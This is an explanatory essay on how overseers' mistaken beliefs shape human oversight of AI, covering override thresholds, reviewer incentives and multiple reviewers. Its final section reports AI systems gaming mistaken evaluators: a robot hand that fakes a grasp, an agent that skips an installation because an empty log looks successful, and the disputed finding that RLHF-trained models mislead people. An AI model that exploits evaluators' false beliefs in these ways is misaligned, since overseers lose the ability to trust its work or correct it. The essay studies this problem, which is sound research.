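# Mistaken beliefs among the people who oversee AI decisions, and their effect on oversight

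## Who oversees AI decisions, and what counts as a mistaken belief

Human oversight of AI means having people check what an AI system produces and step in when it goes wrong. Hospitals, employers and schools use it as a safeguard, and the European Union's AI Act requires it for systems it classes as high-risk. How well oversight works depends on the people who do it. Some are careless and a few are malicious, but many are conscientious and hold mistaken beliefs. They overestimate or underestimate how often the system errs, think its errors run in the opposite direction, or wrongly believe they would notice them.

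Suppose a teacher receives a pupil's exercise that a grading program has marked 5 out of 10. Four of the five answers are right, so the work deserves an 8. *Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) describes an experiment with 1,339 Greek teachers built around cases like this one. The teacher can keep the 5 or enter a different mark, and her mark is the one that counts. She is an overseer, meaning a person with the task and the power to check an AI system's outputs and to correct, reject or stop them. If she replaces the 5, she overrides the program. The oversight outcome consists of the errors she catches, the errors she misses, and the correct marks she replaces with wrong ones, across all the marks she checks. An override can also correct only part of an error, as when a teacher notices the mark is wrong but raises it only to a 6, which is still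 two marks too low.

Many people deal with AI systems without overseeing them. An ordinary user, such as a pupil who asks a chatbot for help with homework, has no duty to check its answers on anyone else's behalf. A developer builds the system and can retrain it. A regulator writes and enforces rules for whole classes of systems. But one person can hold several of these roles. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a radiologist who reads scans with a diagnostic tool. She is a user while she makes her diagnosis, and an overseer when she rejects the tool's finding or reports a pattern of errors to someone who can fix it. The paper also counts work beyond checking single outputs, which it calls real-time oversight. In systemic oversight, developers watch accuracy over many cases and retrain or redesign the system. In compliance oversight, officers enforce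 the law and the contract. A developer with a false belief about accuracy can do more damage than a radiologist with the same belief, because the developer's decision affects every scan.

### What an overseer needs

In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) treat oversight as mainly a way to reduce risk, and name four conditions a person must meet to do that. The overseer needs causal power, which is the ability to change what the system does or what follows from it. A stop button that does not work gives her only a pseudo-option. She needs epistemic access, which means knowing enough about what the system is doing, what could go wrong, how she could intervene and what would happen if she did. She needs self-control to decide on a course of action and carry it out. Someone who watches an uneventful fleet of self-driving cars all day may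 lose it as her mind wanders. Finally, she needs fitting intentions, which means wanting to reduce the risk while giving proper regard to the other interests at stake.

An overseer who means well but has a false picture of the system meets the condition on intentions but not the one on knowledge. Suppose the teacher believes that grading programs are, if anything, too generous. She wants to be fair, she is alert, and she can enter any mark she likes. But when she sees a 5 next to work that seems to deserve an 8, she concludes that she must have overlooked a fault and leaves the 5 in place.

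Not every false belief has this effect. Sterz and colleagues require overseers to know only enough to achieve the goals of oversight. A radiologist who misunderstands how engineers trained her tool still has the knowledge she needs if she knows which bleeds it misses.

Sterz and colleagues define moral responsibility as causal power, knowledge and self-control together, so an effective overseer is a morally responsible one with fitting intentions. Taken literally, this means the teacher who misjudges the program is not responsible for the mark she lets through, even if two minutes with the answer sheet would have corrected her mistake, because the definition doesn't cover people who ought to have known better. This omission is a serious problem for deciding whom to blame, though it hardly affects finding out why oversight fails.

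The conditions may also affect one another. *Don't blame me* (2026) reports an experiment involving a drone crash. Participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable than those who had one, and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and the crash. This finding is about perceptions, since people can feel ignorant without being ignorant. Still, it suggests that an organisation that takes away an overseer's power may also change what she believes about herself.

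Gaube and colleagues build on these four conditions, but they judge oversight by how much it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. The two approaches can lead to different assessments of the same overseer. A doctor who thinks that a scan-reading tool misses twice as many bleeds as it really does may order more second looks and catch more bleeds. Her knowledge is inaccurate, but she might still reduce harm, at least until the extra scans crowd out other patients. Whether an overseer's belief is false is therefore a separate question from whether it does damage. In the most demanding form of oversight that Gaube and colleagues describe, which they call synergy, the overseer corrects bad outputs and leaves good ones alone, which also limits the risk from her own interventions. Too much or too little trust in the system can prevent her from doing this.

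In Gaube and colleagues' framework, monitoring succeeds only if the relevant information is available and the overseer notices it and interprets it correctly. They list prior beliefs among the things that shape interpretation, so more information will not always help. The teacher in the Greek vignettes had a list showing which answers were right and wrong, but a person can look at such a list and still explain away what it shows.

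### Bias, noise, skill and values

A belief is systematically biased when it errs in a consistent direction, so that the errors do not average out across cases or across the people who share it. Suppose a grading program gets 10 percent of its marks wrong, and five teachers estimate its error rate at 4, 7, 10, 13 and 16 percent. Most of them are wrong, but their average is right, and a school that divides the checking among them will get too much from some and too little from others. If they instead estimate 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 percent, their average is 3 percent, and each of them is likely to check too little. Adding a sixth teacher from the same school will probably not help, because that teacher is likely to underestimate the error rate too.

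Calibration is the agreement between how probable a person thinks something is and how often it turns out true. A teacher who is 90 percent sure of each of a hundred marks but right about only 70 of them is overconfident. A teacher can also know that one mark in ten is wrong and still be mistaken about the direction of the errors, expecting a program to inflate marks when it mostly deflates them.

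Lack of skill is a different problem and, in principle, leads to a different pattern of mistakes. Gaube and colleagues describe monitoring as a signal detection task. Signal detection theory, from the psychology of perception, separates how well a person can tell a signal from noise from how much evidence she requires before reporting one. An overseer who lacks skill cannot tell good outputs from bad ones, so she both misses errors and rejects correct outputs. An overseer who has the skill but overestimates the system requires too much evidence before she steps in, so she misses more errors but rejects fewer correct outputs.

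Her values can also produce that pattern, so it does not prove that she holds a false belief. A teacher who thinks an undeserved high mark is worse than an undeserved low one will also hesitate to raise marks. Values can also lead teachers to raise marks. Some of the Greek teachers wrote to Goulas and colleagues that illness, learning difficulties or family circumstances should count in grading, and one asked how to grade a child who would be married off at 12 if the school held the child back. A teacher who raises that child's mark knows what is on the answer sheet but wants the mark to serve another purpose, so no fact about the program's accuracy would change her mind.

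Bad faith is easier to define than to detect. Sterz and colleagues imagine a racist who oversees a university admission system and deliberately overrides it wherever it ranks people of colour highly. A colleague might instead sincerely but wrongly believe that applicants from a certain kind of school cannot cope with the course. Both would reject good candidates, and their overrides might look much the same in the log. But evidence about how such students actually fare could change the colleague's mind, while it would make no difference to someone who wants to keep people out.

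### What the belief is about

It helps to sort mistaken beliefs by their object, because a remedy for one kind may do nothing for another.

Most obviously, overseers can be mistaken about the system itself, including how often it errs, where, in which direction, and how much harm it can do. They often get their first idea of this from the seller. Scientific American's *AI enters the exam room* (2026) reports that hospitals across the United States adopted a model from the software company Epic to predict sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. Later evaluations found the model substantially less accurate than Epic's marketing had claimed. Epic replies that studies in clinical settings found better outcomes with the model, and that it has since released a second version. Either way, a nurse who believed the original claims would have started with too optimistic a view of the model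 through no fault of her own.

An overseer also has beliefs about the subject of the AI's output, such as a medical claim or a type of job applicant. These beliefs affect her review through confirmation bias, the tendency to seek and favour evidence for what one already believes. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) cites earlier research in which agreeing with an AI's conclusion made people scrutinise its reasoning less. An overseer could know the system's error rate precisely and still approve errors that match her own mistaken beliefs.

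Overseers can also hold mistaken beliefs about their own ability. In-Mind's *Human oversight of AI*, an article for general readers, describes a hypothetical hospital tool called DocBot that diagnoses 90 percent of cases correctly, while doctors manage 80 percent. A doctor who thinks she is the better judge, and overrides DocBot whenever they disagree, lowers the hospital's accuracy to 80 percent. For her overrides to help, she would have to know when she is right and DocBot is wrong, which is harder than knowing her own average. A doctor who underrates herself can also give up a correct diagnosis.

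People can also be wrong about the oversight arrangement itself. Gaube and colleagues worked through a hiring case and found a risk that responsibility would diffuse across two designated overseers. Each may assume that the other has looked closely. An overseer may also believe that her objections lead to changes when nobody reads them. Patients and managers can make this kind of mistake too. According to In-Mind, a doctor's approval may raise patients' trust in DocBot without making its diagnoses more accurate.

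### Belief and conduct

An overseer's beliefs are distinct from her actions. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of experiments on decisions made with AI advice, treats trust as a perception and reliance as observable behaviour. Over-reliance means accepting incorrect advice, and under-reliance means rejecting correct advice, so someone must establish whether the advice was correct before applying either term.

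Automation bias and algorithm aversion describe what people do rather than what they believe. Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated recommendation and neglect evidence against it. Algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject an algorithm's advice that one would accept from a human. A false belief can cause either, but so can other things. Sterz and colleagues mention exhaustion and warnings that leave only seconds to respond. They suggest that overseers who must file a report after every override may let a bad output stand because they fear they could not justify changing it. A hiring manager who must both check a system for unfairness and invite only the strongest candidates may neglect the first duty for the second. People in badly designed jobs, by contrast, sometimes override outputs to feel needed.

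Automation bias can even grow out of a true belief. Sterz and colleagues note that when a system is reliable, it is rational for an overseer to turn her attention to other work, and that after a long period without trouble this can become what psychologists call "learned carelessness". She may still be right about the error rate, but she has stopped looking for errors.

People may follow a machine without trusting it. Becker's Hospital Review's *Nurses vs. AI*, which relays a Wall Street Journal report, describes Melissa Beebe, an oncology nurse in California who received an alert that one of her patients had sepsis. She was sure that the alert was wrong and that the algorithm had failed to account for the patient's leukaemia. Hospital rules required nurses to follow the sepsis protocol once the system had flagged a patient. She needed a doctor's approval to override it, and she said she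 could face disciplinary action if she turned out to be wrong. So she drew the patient's blood, although this created a risk of infection. An analyst who saw only that she had complied might conclude that she trusted the algorithm too much. Training her to be more sceptical would not have changed her decision, but a different rule about overrides might have.

### What a study has to measure

To show that a mistaken belief changed an oversight outcome, a study has to measure what the overseer believed, what was true, and what she decided. *Trust and Reliance in XAI* (2022), a paper on AI systems that explain their outputs, warns that researchers who use only questionnaires may wrongly assume that people will act on the trust they report, while researchers who record only behaviour may infer trust that is not there, as they would with Beebe.

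Judging whether an overseer's belief about a system is mistaken requires an independent check of the same outputs the overseer saw. A belief that the system errs one time in ten may be correct at the hospital that tested it but wrong at another. Counting how often the overseer agreed with the system is also not enough to judge the overseer's decisions. Someone who accepts every output of a system that is 90 percent accurate will make the correct decision 90 percent of the time without catching any errors.

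Even with all three measurements, cause and effect can stay unclear, because people may adjust what they say they believe to fit what they have just done. Goulas and colleagues asked teachers about the grader's ability and fairness only after the teachers had entered their marks, so they call their evidence on the psychological channels suggestive. In a stronger design, researchers would try to change the belief in a randomly chosen group, keep the cases, time and penalties the same for everyone, and check whether the belief changed and the decisions changed with it.

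Few studies go that far. Of the 22 that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 used a sequential protocol, in which participants typically judge a case alone, see the AI's advice, and then judge again. Researchers can use this protocol to measure how far the advice shifted a decision, but not to identify which belief, if any, caused the shift. Participants were also novices in 20 of the 22 studies, so this research has so far mostly measured the behavior of people who do not oversee AI systems for a living.

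## Theory: when a wrong belief changes the decision to override

A false belief about an AI system changes the outcome of oversight only if the overseer acts differently because of it. Decision theory can show when that should happen. In the simplest useful model, an overseer starts with a belief about how often the system errs, looks at a single output, and then accepts or overrides it.

### The override threshold

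Suppose that accepting a wrong output costs M, overriding a right one costs N, and correct decisions cost nothing. Let p be the overseer's probability, after she has looked, that the output is wrong. If she accepts it, her expected cost is p × M. If she overrides it, her expected cost is (1 − p) × N. Overriding is cheaper when

p > N / (M + N).

If a missed error does 7 units of harm and a needless override does 3, the threshold for overriding is a 3/10 chance of error. An overseer who sees a higher chance than that should override, even if the output is more likely right than wrong. If the two harms are swapped, the threshold rises to 7/10.

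Medicine has used this rule since 1975, when Pauker and Kassirer introduced it to find the probability of disease at which a doctor should be indifferent between treating and not treating (*Should Malaria Treatment Be Guided by a Point of Care Rapid Test?*). *How do physicians decide to treat* gives the example of a sore throat that may be a streptococcal infection. The doctor estimates the probability of infection and weighs the benefits of an antibiotic against its harms. *Dual Processing Model for Medical Decision-Making* writes the threshold as 1 / (1 + B/H), where B is the net benefit of treating the sick and H is the net harm of treating the healthy. With a benefit of 7 and a harm of 3, the threshold is again 30 percent.

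The overseer's p combines her belief about the error rate with her own evidence. Bayes' rule, which combines them, is simplest in odds form. A 10 percent error rate means odds of 1 to 9 that any given output is wrong. She multiplies those odds by the likelihood ratio, which is how often she would see this evidence when the output is wrong divided by how often she would see it when the output is right.

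### A thousand outputs

Suppose a system produces 1,000 outputs, of which 100 are wrong. An overseer checks each output, and something looks wrong to her (an "alarm") on 80 percent of the wrong ones and 10 percent of the right ones. That makes 170 alarms, 80 of them justified. The likelihood ratio for an error is 8 when there is an alarm and 2/9 when there is none.

If the overseer correctly believes that the system errs 10 percent of the time, she puts the chance of error at 47 percent after an alarm and 2.4 percent otherwise. She therefore overrides the 170 outputs that raised an alarm. She misses 20 errors, for a loss of 140, and needlessly overrides 90 correct outputs, for a loss of 270, which makes a total of 410. With no overseer, the 100 errors would produce a loss of 700.

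Now keep the system and her eyesight the same, and change only what she believes.

| Believed error rate | Chance of error after an alarm | Chance of error without one | What she overrides | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 14% | 0.5% | Nothing | 700 |
| 10% (true) | 47% | 2.4% | Outputs that raise an alarm | 410 |
| 40% | 84% | 13% | Outputs that raise an alarm | 410 |
| 70% | 95% | 34% | Everything | 2,700 |

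The overseer who believes the error rate is 2 percent notices something odd about 80 of the 100 errors but dismisses her suspicion each time, so the result is the same as if she had never looked. The overseer who believes it is 70 percent catches every error but also overrides 900 correct outputs, and the total loss is nearly four times what it would be with no overseer.

Believing that the error rate is 40 percent when it is really 10 percent does no damage in this example. The overseer overrides when the odds of an error exceed 3 to 7. An alarm multiplies her odds by 8, so it takes her over that threshold if she starts above 3/56, which is a believed error rate of about 5 percent. A check without an alarm multiplies her odds by 2/9, so she stays under the threshold if she starts below 27/14, or about 66 percent. Anyone whose belief lies between 5 and 66 percent therefore makes the same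 decisions, overriding after an alarm and not otherwise. This means the size of a mistake doesn't reliably predict its consequences. Correcting a colleague's belief from 40 percent to 10 would change nothing, while moving another's from 4 percent to 6 would cut the cost from 700 to 410.

A person can also misjudge harm to some extent without changing her decisions. In the example, a missed error is about 2.3 times as harmful as a needless override. Someone who knows the true error rate will override when there is an alarm, and only then, as long as she believes this ratio is between 1.1 and 40.

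She can also misjudge her own check. Suppose she knows the system's error rate but thinks she raises an alarm on 40 percent of correct outputs, when the true figure is 10 percent. After an alarm, she puts the chance that the output is wrong at 18 percent, so she ignores the alarm. Overrating her check does no harm in this model, because she would act on every alarm even if she judged her check correctly, but it could do harm if she could ask for a second opinion on outputs that looked fine to her. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) attributes people's under-response to AI predictions more to overconfidence in their own information than to distrust of the AI.

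An overseer who never overrides the system is not necessarily mistaken. If the system's true error rate were 2 percent, accepting every output would lead to a loss of 140 per thousand outputs, while acting on every alarm would lead to a loss of 322, mostly from needless overrides. Accepting every output can therefore be the best policy in one hospital and a serious failure in another.

### Seeing errors and objecting to them

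In *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024) use signal detection theory to describe the overseer's task. They call her ability to detect errors sensitivity and her readiness to report them response bias. In the example, the error rate the overseer believes the AI has affects only her response bias.

Suppose each output gets a score for how suspicious it makes the overseer. Scores for right outputs form a bell curve around a low average, and scores for wrong outputs form one around a higher average. Sensitivity, d′, is the distance between the two averages in standard deviations. The criterion, c, is the score at which she starts to object, measured from the midpoint between the averages. A lower c means that she objects more readily. An overseer who objects to 80 percent of wrong outputs and 10 percent of right ones has a d′ of about 2.1 and a c of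 about 0.2.

This version also shows that the wide safe range depends on the overseer in the table having only two kinds of evidence, an alarm or none. If she can use the exact strength of her suspicion, every change in her belief moves the cutoff and changes what she does with some borderline outputs. With the same d′ and the best cutoff for each belief, the losses per thousand outputs are about 356 for the true belief of 10 percent, 469 for 2 percent, 603 for 40 percent and 1,092 for 70 percent. The belief of 40 percent is no longer harmless, but the extreme beliefs do less damage than in the table, because the overseer who believes 2 percent still objects to the most glaring errors and catches about 35 of the 100. Small mistakes still add little, with a belief of 15 percent producing a loss only 4 percent higher than the true belief does.

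People may not move their cutoffs this far. *Identifying Inefficient Strategies in Automation-Aided Signal Detection* (2022) tested an older theory that operators shift their cutoff in the direction an automated aid suggests, but by less than they should. If overseers also adjust too little to their own beliefs, a false belief would do less damage, and correcting it would help less.

A mistaken belief about the subject matter can lower the overseer's sensitivity to errors. Suppose all 100 of the system's errors agree with her mistaken belief, so only 20 look suspicious to her instead of 80. If she keeps overriding the decisions that look suspicious, she misses 80 errors and still makes 90 needless overrides, for a total loss of 830. The loss with no overseer would be 700. Telling her the system's true error rate would not make the 80 missed errors look suspicious to her.

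For the same reason, it is risky to judge an overseer by the errors she catches. An overseer who overrides everything will catch every error. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), which studies language models rather than people as overseers, distinguishes two possible effects of a longer record of an AI's reasoning. It might lower d′, making errors harder to spot, or lower c, making the overseer reject more work, including more correct work. Telling these effects apart requires counting needless overrides as well as caught errors.

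Langer and colleagues extend the approach to unfair outputs, where someone must first choose a standard of fairness. One person checking a hiring tool might think it is fair if equally qualified men and women have the same chance of an interview, while another thinks it should invite men and women in equal proportions. Each could apply her own standard perfectly and still look insensitive to unfairness when judged by the other's.

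### Why more reviewers may not help

Organisations often respond to missed errors by adding a second or third check, which works well when overseers make mistakes independently. Suppose three overseers each use the check described above and know the true error rate, and they override an output whenever at least two of them want to. Each misses 20 percent of errors, so the chance that at least two miss a wrong output and let it through is 3 × 0.2² × 0.8 + 0.2³, or about 10 percent. Needless overrides fall from 10 percent of correct outputs to about 3 percent. Excluding wages, the total cost drops from 410 to about 148, and with five overseers it would be about 64.

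Now suppose all three believe the system errs only 2 percent of the time. Each dismisses her own alarms, all three vote to accept every output, and the cost is 700. Three hundred reviewers with this belief would do no better, because adding people does not reduce an error they all share. If each person's estimate is off by a shared amount b plus an independent amount with variance s², the expected squared error of the average of n estimates is b² + s²/n, and only the second term shrinks as n grows.

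The three could do better by comparing what they saw before they decide, because a vote doesn't reveal the alarms that each of them explained away. When all three have an alarm about the same output, the combined evidence multiplies the odds of error by 512. Even someone who believes the error rate is 2 percent should then conclude that this output has a 91 percent chance of being wrong. By pooling their evidence, the three would catch about half the errors and reduce the cost to 344. But pooling can't help if their shared belief stopped the alarms from going off, as with errors that look right to everyone. Panels of judges therefore need members who differ in what they believe as well as in what they notice.

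The overseer and the AI can also share sources. Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, model a person who sees an AI's recommendation, adds her own information and decides. They assume correlation neglect, meaning she treats the recommendation as independent of her own evidence when both partly rest on the same facts. Suppose a doctor thinks a disease is as likely as not, and a blood test raises the odds to 4 to 1, or 80 percent. If the AI's recommendation rests on the same test but she treats it as new evidence, she counts the test twice and arrives at 16 to 1, or 94 percent.

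In this model, the benefit of AI advice is the value of the new information it brings minus a penalty for misusing it. When the person and the AI share few sources, she gains from the advice despite her mistake. With moderate overlap, a weak AI makes her decisions worse, and only a sufficiently capable one makes up for the double counting. With high overlap, the person with AI advice is never the best choice, and the decision should go to either the person or the AI alone, whichever is better. Amin and colleagues also argue that the overlap stays roughly constant as the AI improves, as long as it draws on a fixed pool of accessible sources, so a better model does not remove the double counting.

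Alex Moehring of Purdue University, who found double counting among radiologists, says in Wharton's *Why Adding a Human Doesn't Automatically Make AI Better* that a slightly weaker AI can sometimes be a better partner if it learned from information the human does not see.

### Neglect without a mistake

The analysis so far has assumed that checking takes no effort. When it does, even an overseer with entirely accurate beliefs may stop checking. Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* summarises research on this problem by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, who call it the human-AI contracting paradox. As AI errors become rarer, a reviewer is less likely to find one, so an employer must pay her more and more to keep looking.

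*Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (Yin, Su and Li, 2026) generalizes this. An AI errs with probability p, and a reviewer chooses how much effort to make. More effort gives her a better chance of correcting an error, but her employer cannot observe her effort. In the simplest case, effort e runs from 0 to 1 and equals her chance of catching an error. She earns R for every correct final output, and making effort e is as bad for her as losing e²/2 in pay. Effort increases her pay only when the AI is wrong, so it adds R × p × e to her expected pay, and she does best by setting e equal to R × p. To get her to catch half the errors, the employer must pay 5 per correct output if the AI errs 10 percent of the time, 50 if it errs 1 percent of the time, and 500 if it errs 0.1 percent of the time.

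Yin and colleagues prove that under any payment linear in accuracy, the cost of sustaining a given effort grows at least in proportion to 1/p. If more elaborate schemes, including random spot checks and bonuses for overall accuracy, depend only on whether the final outputs are correct, their cost also grows without limit as p approaches zero. The lower bound for those schemes grows much more slowly, with the logarithm of 1/p.

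Other models lead to similar conclusions through different mechanisms. In Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, the drop in human effort can outweigh the gain in the AI's accuracy, so that the human and AI together perform worse with a better algorithm. *Toward a Bad Job Economy* (Fahn, Li and Sun, 2026) assumes that AI makes satisfactory work especially easy to produce. Firms must then pay more to get better work, and they may replace well-paid jobs that demand effort with poorly paid ones that do not.

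The reviewer in the contracting model knows p exactly, so a briefing on the true error rate would not make her try harder. It would for a reviewer who mistakenly trusts the system, although her work may look just as careless. If the AI errs 10 percent of the time and the pay is 5, a well-informed reviewer catches half the errors. One who believes the rate is 2 percent sets her effort at 5 × 0.02 = 0.1 and catches a tenth of them. Telling her the true rate would raise her effort to the well-informed level without raising her pay per output, while an employer who relied on money alone would have to pay her five times as much.

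Yin and colleagues propose that the employer deliberately plant errors in a known share of the AI's outputs and pay the reviewer a bonus for each one she corrects. With planted errors in 5 percent of tasks and a bonus of 10, the reviewer chooses an effort of one half, regardless of the AI's natural error rate or her belief about it. But their model assumes that reviewers never change a correct output to a wrong one, which real reviewers do. In the earlier example, the overseer with the alarms should accept every output from a system that errs 2 percent of the time. Planted errors raise the share of wrong outputs in her queue to about 7 percent, which is above the 5 percent at which she starts acting on alarms. She will then also override many correct outputs.

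Knowing where a system fails would help more than either pay or planted errors. Wharton's summary recommends AI that is predictably strong at some tasks and predictably weak at others. Suppose that 90 of the 100 errors in the example fall within a recognisable group of 200 outputs. An overseer who knows this can check those 200 and accept the other 800 unread. She reads a fifth of the outputs, and her total cost falls from 410 to 229. She could not do this if she knew only that the system errs 10 percent of the time, even though that belief is true.

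### What the models leave out

In the example, the alarm rates stay the same whatever the overseer believes. Real attention varies, and Gaube and colleagues note that people are poor at passive monitoring over long periods. A belief of 6 percent is harmless in the table because the overseer still looks as carefully as before. If that belief also makes her skim, her sensitivity falls and she misses errors that the simple model counts as caught. The contracting models include effort, but they treat it as something people supply for money. That doesn't describe a nurse who checks carefully because she cares about her patients, and the mathematics can't determine how well such motives hold up after months of correct outputs.

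M and N measure losses to everyone affected, but an overseer also faces consequences of her own. Melissa Beebe, the nurse who drew blood after a sepsis alert she thought was wrong, risked discipline for a mistaken override but not for following the protocol. Her personal threshold for overriding could therefore have been close to 100 percent even if her beliefs were perfectly accurate. *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) argues more broadly that research on reliance tends to overlook performance metrics, rewards and accountability. In the example, an overseer who knows all the true rates will ignore every alarm if a needless override is about as bad for her personally as a missed error.

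Finally, an overseer can't learn from a single check, but she can from many. If she believes the error rate is 2 percent, she would expect about 114 alarms per thousand outputs, and should notice when she gets 170. She might conclude that the AI errs more often than she thought, or equally that she is too suspicious. Outside feedback could show her which is true, but her own decisions limit how much she gets. If she accepts everything, she finds out only about errors that someone later reports, and if she overrides everything, she may never see that the original outputs were fine. Even with good feedback she may draw the wrong lesson, since *Human Learning about AI* (2024) proposes that people judge an AI by the features that matter for human performance. A teacher who sees a program mark a hard essay well might then trust it with simple sums, although a program can fail at tasks that people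 find easier than the ones it does well.

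## Theory: what an AI system learns from an evaluator who is mistaken

OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes an attempt to teach a simulated robot hand to grasp an object. People watched pairs of short video clips and picked the one that came closer to the goal. The hand learned to hover between the camera and the object so that it appeared to be holding the object, and the evaluators rewarded this because they believed it was a grasp.

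Developers call this method reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) and have used versions of it for ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. People compare examples of a system's behaviour, a second program called a reward model learns to predict their choices, and the system then learns to behave in ways the reward model scores highly. In one experiment, an evaluator taught a simulated figure to do a backflip by making about 900 comparisons in under an hour, while the system practised for about 70 simulated hours. The reward model scored that practice in her place, and it would have reproduced any mistake she made consistently.

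Random slips do much less harm than mistaken beliefs. Suppose evaluators choose a real grasp over a miss 73 percent of the time. A few hundred comparisons will show that they prefer grasping, despite the slips. But if they choose hovering over a miss 73 percent of the time because they mistake it for a grasp, the same number of comparisons will make it look just as clear that they prefer hovering. Collecting more comparisons increases the reward model's confidence in this wrong conclusion.

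In the earlier example of a thousand outputs, the system made 100 errors whatever the overseer believed, and her beliefs affected only how many she caught. When the system also learns from her judgements, her beliefs affect which errors it makes. This could happen with the Greek teachers if a company retrained its grading program on their corrections. If a piece of work deserved an 8 and a teacher raised its mark from 5 to only 6, the program would learn that 6 was the right mark.

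### Value and feedback

Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, describe the gap between what an evaluator wants and what she rewards with two sums. In simplified notation, the true value of a piece of behaviour is

V = w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + … + wₙfₙ

and the feedback she gives is

F = w₁b₁ + w₂b₂ + … + wₙbₙ.

Features 1 to n are things about the behaviour that the evaluator might care about. The value fᵢ is 1 if feature i is present and 0 if it is absent. Her belief that it is present is bᵢ, which can lie between 0 and 1 if she is unsure. The weight wᵢ is how much she likes the feature, and it is negative if she dislikes it. Both sums use the same weights, so this evaluator wants the right things and can be mistaken only about what happened.

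For the robot hand, let feature 1 be "the hand is holding the ball", with a weight of 10, and feature 2 be "the hand is blocking the view of the ball", with a weight of 0 because the evaluator doesn't care about it. When the hand hovers, feature 1 is absent and feature 2 is present, so the value is V = 10 × 0 + 0 × 1 = 0. The evaluator believes the hand is holding the ball and not blocking the view, so her feedback is F = 10 × 1 + 0 × 0 = 10. A real grasp has a value of 10 and also gets feedback of 10.

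Hovering scores the same as a successful grasp, but grasping is harder. If the hand succeeds in 6 attempts out of 10 and the evaluator recognises the failures, trying to grasp scores an average of 6, while hovering scores 10 every time. The system will therefore grasp less often as it gets better at earning high scores.

### Evaluators who see only part of what happens

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, had already worked out what this kind of training leads to when the evaluator sees only part of the system's behaviour, such as a log file. In their model, she assigns a probability to each sequence of events that could have produced the log. She then uses these probabilities to compare the expected value of two logs, and the larger the difference, the more likely she is to choose the one with the higher expected value.

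In the model, the evaluator can hold almost any beliefs. She can be badly wrong, and she doesn't have to follow Bayes' rule. But the model assumes a single evaluator whose values stay fixed, and the main theorem also requires that the same events always produce the same log. The paper acknowledges that real people don't choose as neatly as the model assumes, and says the problems in practice will probably be at least as bad as those in the model.

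Lang and colleagues define two failures by comparing the system's behaviour with the best behaviour available. In deceptive inflation, the evaluator overestimates the system's behaviour more, on average, and it looks better to her. In overjustification, she underestimates the behaviour less, but it is actually worse. Lang and colleagues compare overjustification to a doctoral student who spends all of a weekly one-hour meeting going over last week's work. The supervisor learns more about the student's efforts, but they have no time left to plan the next steps.

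The theorem applies when a worse behaviour looks better to the evaluator than the best behaviour does. At least one of the two failures must then occur. Suppose the best behaviour is worth 10 but looks worth 8, while the trained system's behaviour is worth 6 but looks worth 9. The evaluator's error, apparent value minus true value, has risen from −2 to +3, so she must be overestimating more, underestimating less, or both. Overestimating more is deceptive inflation if the behaviour also looks better than before, as it does here. Underestimating less is overjustification if the behaviour is also worse than before, which is also true here.

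The type of failure can depend on the direction of the evaluator's mistake. In one simulation, an agent had to install two pieces of software. Installing the second successfully normally left no message in the log, and neither did skipping it. The agent could also install it and print a long report, which the evaluator would rather not see. When the simulated evaluator took an empty log to mean a 90 percent chance that the installation had succeeded, the agent learned to skip it. When she put the chance at 10 percent, the agent learned to print the long report. In both cases, the best choice was to install the software without printing the report.

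The evaluator's reading of an empty log depends on what she believes about the system. Lang and colleagues note that if she knew exactly how the system behaved and reasoned perfectly, her feedback would steer it correctly even though she saw only the log. This condition is hard to meet because training keeps changing the behaviour. Suppose that at the start, 9 in 10 empty logs come from successful installations, so her estimate of 90 percent is accurate. Once the agent has learned to skip the step, none of them do, and her estimate is wrong even though it hasn't changed.

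The theorem describes what a system would do if it had unlimited comparisons to learn from and performed perfectly by the evaluator's standard. Real training stops well short of that, so the theorem shows which way training pushes a system but can't predict how far it will push a particular one.

### An experiment with real evaluators, and a dispute about it

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tried to measure the effect on people. They used language models with 7 billion parameters, which are small by current standards. One model answered questions about long passages by choosing between two answers and arguing for its choice. Thirty-five evaluators, many of them teachers, writers or editors, had three minutes to decide which answer was right. Another model wrote computer programs, and ten students who knew the programming language had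 ten minutes to judge whether each program worked. They could run the program and write their own tests. Nobody told the evaluators whether an output came from the model before or after it was trained with feedback.

The researchers trained the question-answering model once on people's judgements of similar answers and once on general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare chatbots. For programming they had too few human judgements, so they rewarded programs for passing the two easiest tests. In a pilot study, evaluators had mostly relied on a few simple tests of their own.

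| Task and source of the reward | Evaluators' error rate, before and after training | Share of wrong outputs they approved, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, judgements of similar answers | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, general chatbot preferences | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

With the first kind of training, evaluators did worse than chance. In all three cases, they approved 6 to 14 percentage points more outputs after training, although the models' answers were hardly more accurate. The evaluators weren't putting in less effort, since they spent at least as long on the trained models' outputs. When Wen and colleagues rewarded the models for being right instead, the models' wrong outputs fooled people far less often.

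But the training may have been faulty. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll reported major bugs in the code that made the training unrealistic and unusually easy for a model to exploit. They fixed the bugs for one of the experiments and found no evidence for the original claims. In *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, a post about the same work, they say their retest was not comprehensive.

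The evaluators did misjudge the trained models' outputs more often, but the criticism casts doubt on whether training without the bugs would have produced such outputs. The figures in the table are therefore poor estimates of how ordinary RLHF affects evaluators, though one corrected experiment is not enough to show that it has no effect.

### Using the mistaken belief as evidence

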